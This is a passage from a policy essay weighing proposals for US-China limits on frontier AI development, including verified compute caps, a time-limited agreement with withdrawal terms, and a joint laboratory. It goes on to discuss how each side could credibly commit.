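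Finke recommends that the limits start at once and last five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

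He chose four months because that was about the fastest anyone had built a data center for frontier AI, so members would have time to respond if an outside country began to catch up. But the clause would also apply to members, so China would have four months' warning before American companies began to train larger models. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A government that distrusts the leader would probably want a longer notice period, or a physical obstacle to restarting.

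Some proposals include such an obstacle. Finke describes schemes in which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop the others' work by withholding its key. Without such a scheme, he thinks, the great powers would keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Patell and Guest's power shift problem would then return.

If the cap has a fixed end date and companies expect it to lapse, they can spend the last year stockpiling chips and research for a sprint, and each government will suspect the other's companies of doing so. Tying the end of the cap to actual progress would avoid some of this, but progress is harder to judge. A council of experts might disagree with governments about which risks mattered most. Using a low number of AI accidents as the test would invite sabotage, and a low number would be weak evidence of what larger systems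 might do.

Scher and colleagues want a globally monitored development project to exist before the limits end. Finke thinks governments could easily tell whether such a project existed, but that creating one would be much harder. If the condition required China or the United States to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a country that scraps missiles can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up better AI also gives up medicines, inventions and growth. They therefore look for a way for both countries to have the technology at the same time. Since software can be copied at almost no cost, the leader could end the race by sharing its best model. But each government would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better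 one.

They propose a joint laboratory that would always be the best in the world. A top American company and a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge. Both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory and help it gather the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power used to run the models about equally, because a country gains little from a model if it cannot run many copies.

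Dividing computing power for running models equally would be a very large American concession. If that power is split about nine to one, as Parrack estimates for AI computing as a whole, the United States would have to give up four-ninths of its own. It would also have to reverse its export controls.

The laboratory would not remove the need for verification either. Its staff would learn the best methods and could take them home, where either government might secretly improve on them. The plan works only if no national project can overtake the joint one. The surest way to check is to track large clusters of chips, which is much of what a verified limit requires.

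It also differs from the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members could not leave with a copy of the whole industry. A country that left the laboratory would still have the current model, but it would lose access to later ones and to any computing power on the other side's territory. How strongly the arrangement bound each country would therefore depend on where the chips were, which Goldstein and Salib do not specify.

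| Design | What the two sides must verify | What they control together | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified limits (Scher and colleagues; Barnett) | Training runs, chip stocks, new chips and research | The level of the cap | The rival resumes too |
| Limits with a way out (Finke) | The same, plus proof that the conditions are met | The conditions for raising the cap | The same, and some loss of reputation |
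| Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | No larger secret project, and an equal split of computing power | Staff, money, computing power and the basic model | Later models, and any chips on the other side's soil |

### Can China commit?

An American promise is not much use without a Chinese one. China has no free press, independent courts or opposition party to expose a secret program, and under Ikenberry's theory, outsiders have little reason to trust a government whose actions they cannot observe. Patell and Guest list how China might bind itself as a question for later research.

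Supporters of limits answer that inspection can replace openness. China kept trade promises when foreigners could see the tariffs and quotas, and chips are easier to trace than subsidies. A handful of factories, mostly outside China, make nearly all the best chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in fairly few large data centers. Barnett wants governments to preserve this concentration because it makes checking possible. But the concentration is shrinking, since export controls give China a strong reason to build its own factories. Smuggled chips leave no records, and military sites may be closed to inspectors.

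Katzke and Futerman add that the more dangerous a race is, the more imperfection in verification both sides should tolerate. This is only partly right, because higher stakes can also make cheating more rewarding. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, one hidden project would be enough to gain it, and AI limits would face the same difficulty as the atomic talks of 1946. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, each side would gain less by cheating and an agreement would be easier to keep, though there would also be less reason to make one.

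### Giving away the lead

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both countries may fear runaway AI and still disagree over who stays ahead, who inspects whose military sites and who benefits afterward. To attract China, the AI Futures Project's plan gives it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks Washington would refuse those terms. Terms that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

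The proposals' supporters mostly accept what the United States would have to give up. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would end the US lead and that verification could leak secrets. Goldstein and Salib write that peace would require only "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Patell and Guest's calculation supports this view in one respect, because a lead is worth less than it looks if it provokes a war. Katzke and Futerman would add that spying may erase much of the lead anyway.

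These replies are strongest if the lead is short. A seven-month lead is not much to give up for a working system of inspection, but officials who expect AI to improve itself quickly may value it highly. Friedman's dilemma is therefore partly a matter of timing. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles after it had caught up, and China might do the same, but by then the United States would have less to offer. A cap that rose in agreed stages might suit both sides better than the United States giving up its lead all at once, since each side could stop if the other did. The American plan of 1946 also had stages, but it let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage.

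### The next administration

American promises also tend not to last. The United States left the ABM Treaty after thirty years and the INF Treaty after thirty-one. Finke recounts that it withdrew from the Paris Agreement as soon as the three-year minimum had passed, rejoined soon afterward, and began to leave again four years later. These reversals give Chinese planners a clear example of the type shift problem.

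A law would help, because a president cannot repeal one alone. But Congress has repeatedly failed to tighten its control over the use of force, and the Senate might not approve a treaty that opened American laboratories to Chinese inspectors. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can renew a promise under each new government. That may reassure Beijing for a year or two, but it cannot show what future presidents will do.

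Shorter obligations require less of future governments. Finke's five years would span one or two presidential elections, and a Chinese government could judge each renewal on recent behavior. Reciprocal limits also discourage violations, because a president who breaks them frees China to do the same. This restrains a leading state only while it still cares what its rival builds, and it would stop caring once it had a decisive advantage. Chips held abroad, or keys in foreign hands, would best protect an agreement against a change of president, which would also make them the hardest measures to get through any Congress.

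### What Chinese writers make of it

Chinese scholars who write about cooperation tend to stress common interests. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls on the two countries to work together on developing and governing AI. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology so that experts at least understand each other's terms. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that both countries have a strong interest in AI safety despite their rivalry. Wong suggests joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users and more academic exchange.

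China may want to cooperate without believing that the United States would hold back, and evidence on what it believes is mostly indirect. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the weaker power is safe so long as the stronger one remains vulnerable to it. On that reasoning, a promise would be convincing if it left China able to retaliate, so limits on capability would count for more than assurances about intent. The commentator Xiang Ligang showed the same distrust when he complained about Amodei's slowdown plan.

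Patell and Guest also cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, a White House pledge would not reassure them while American companies pressed ahead, and they might not believe that a company's restraint was its own decision. To convince China, the US government would have to show that it could hold American companies to the same promise.
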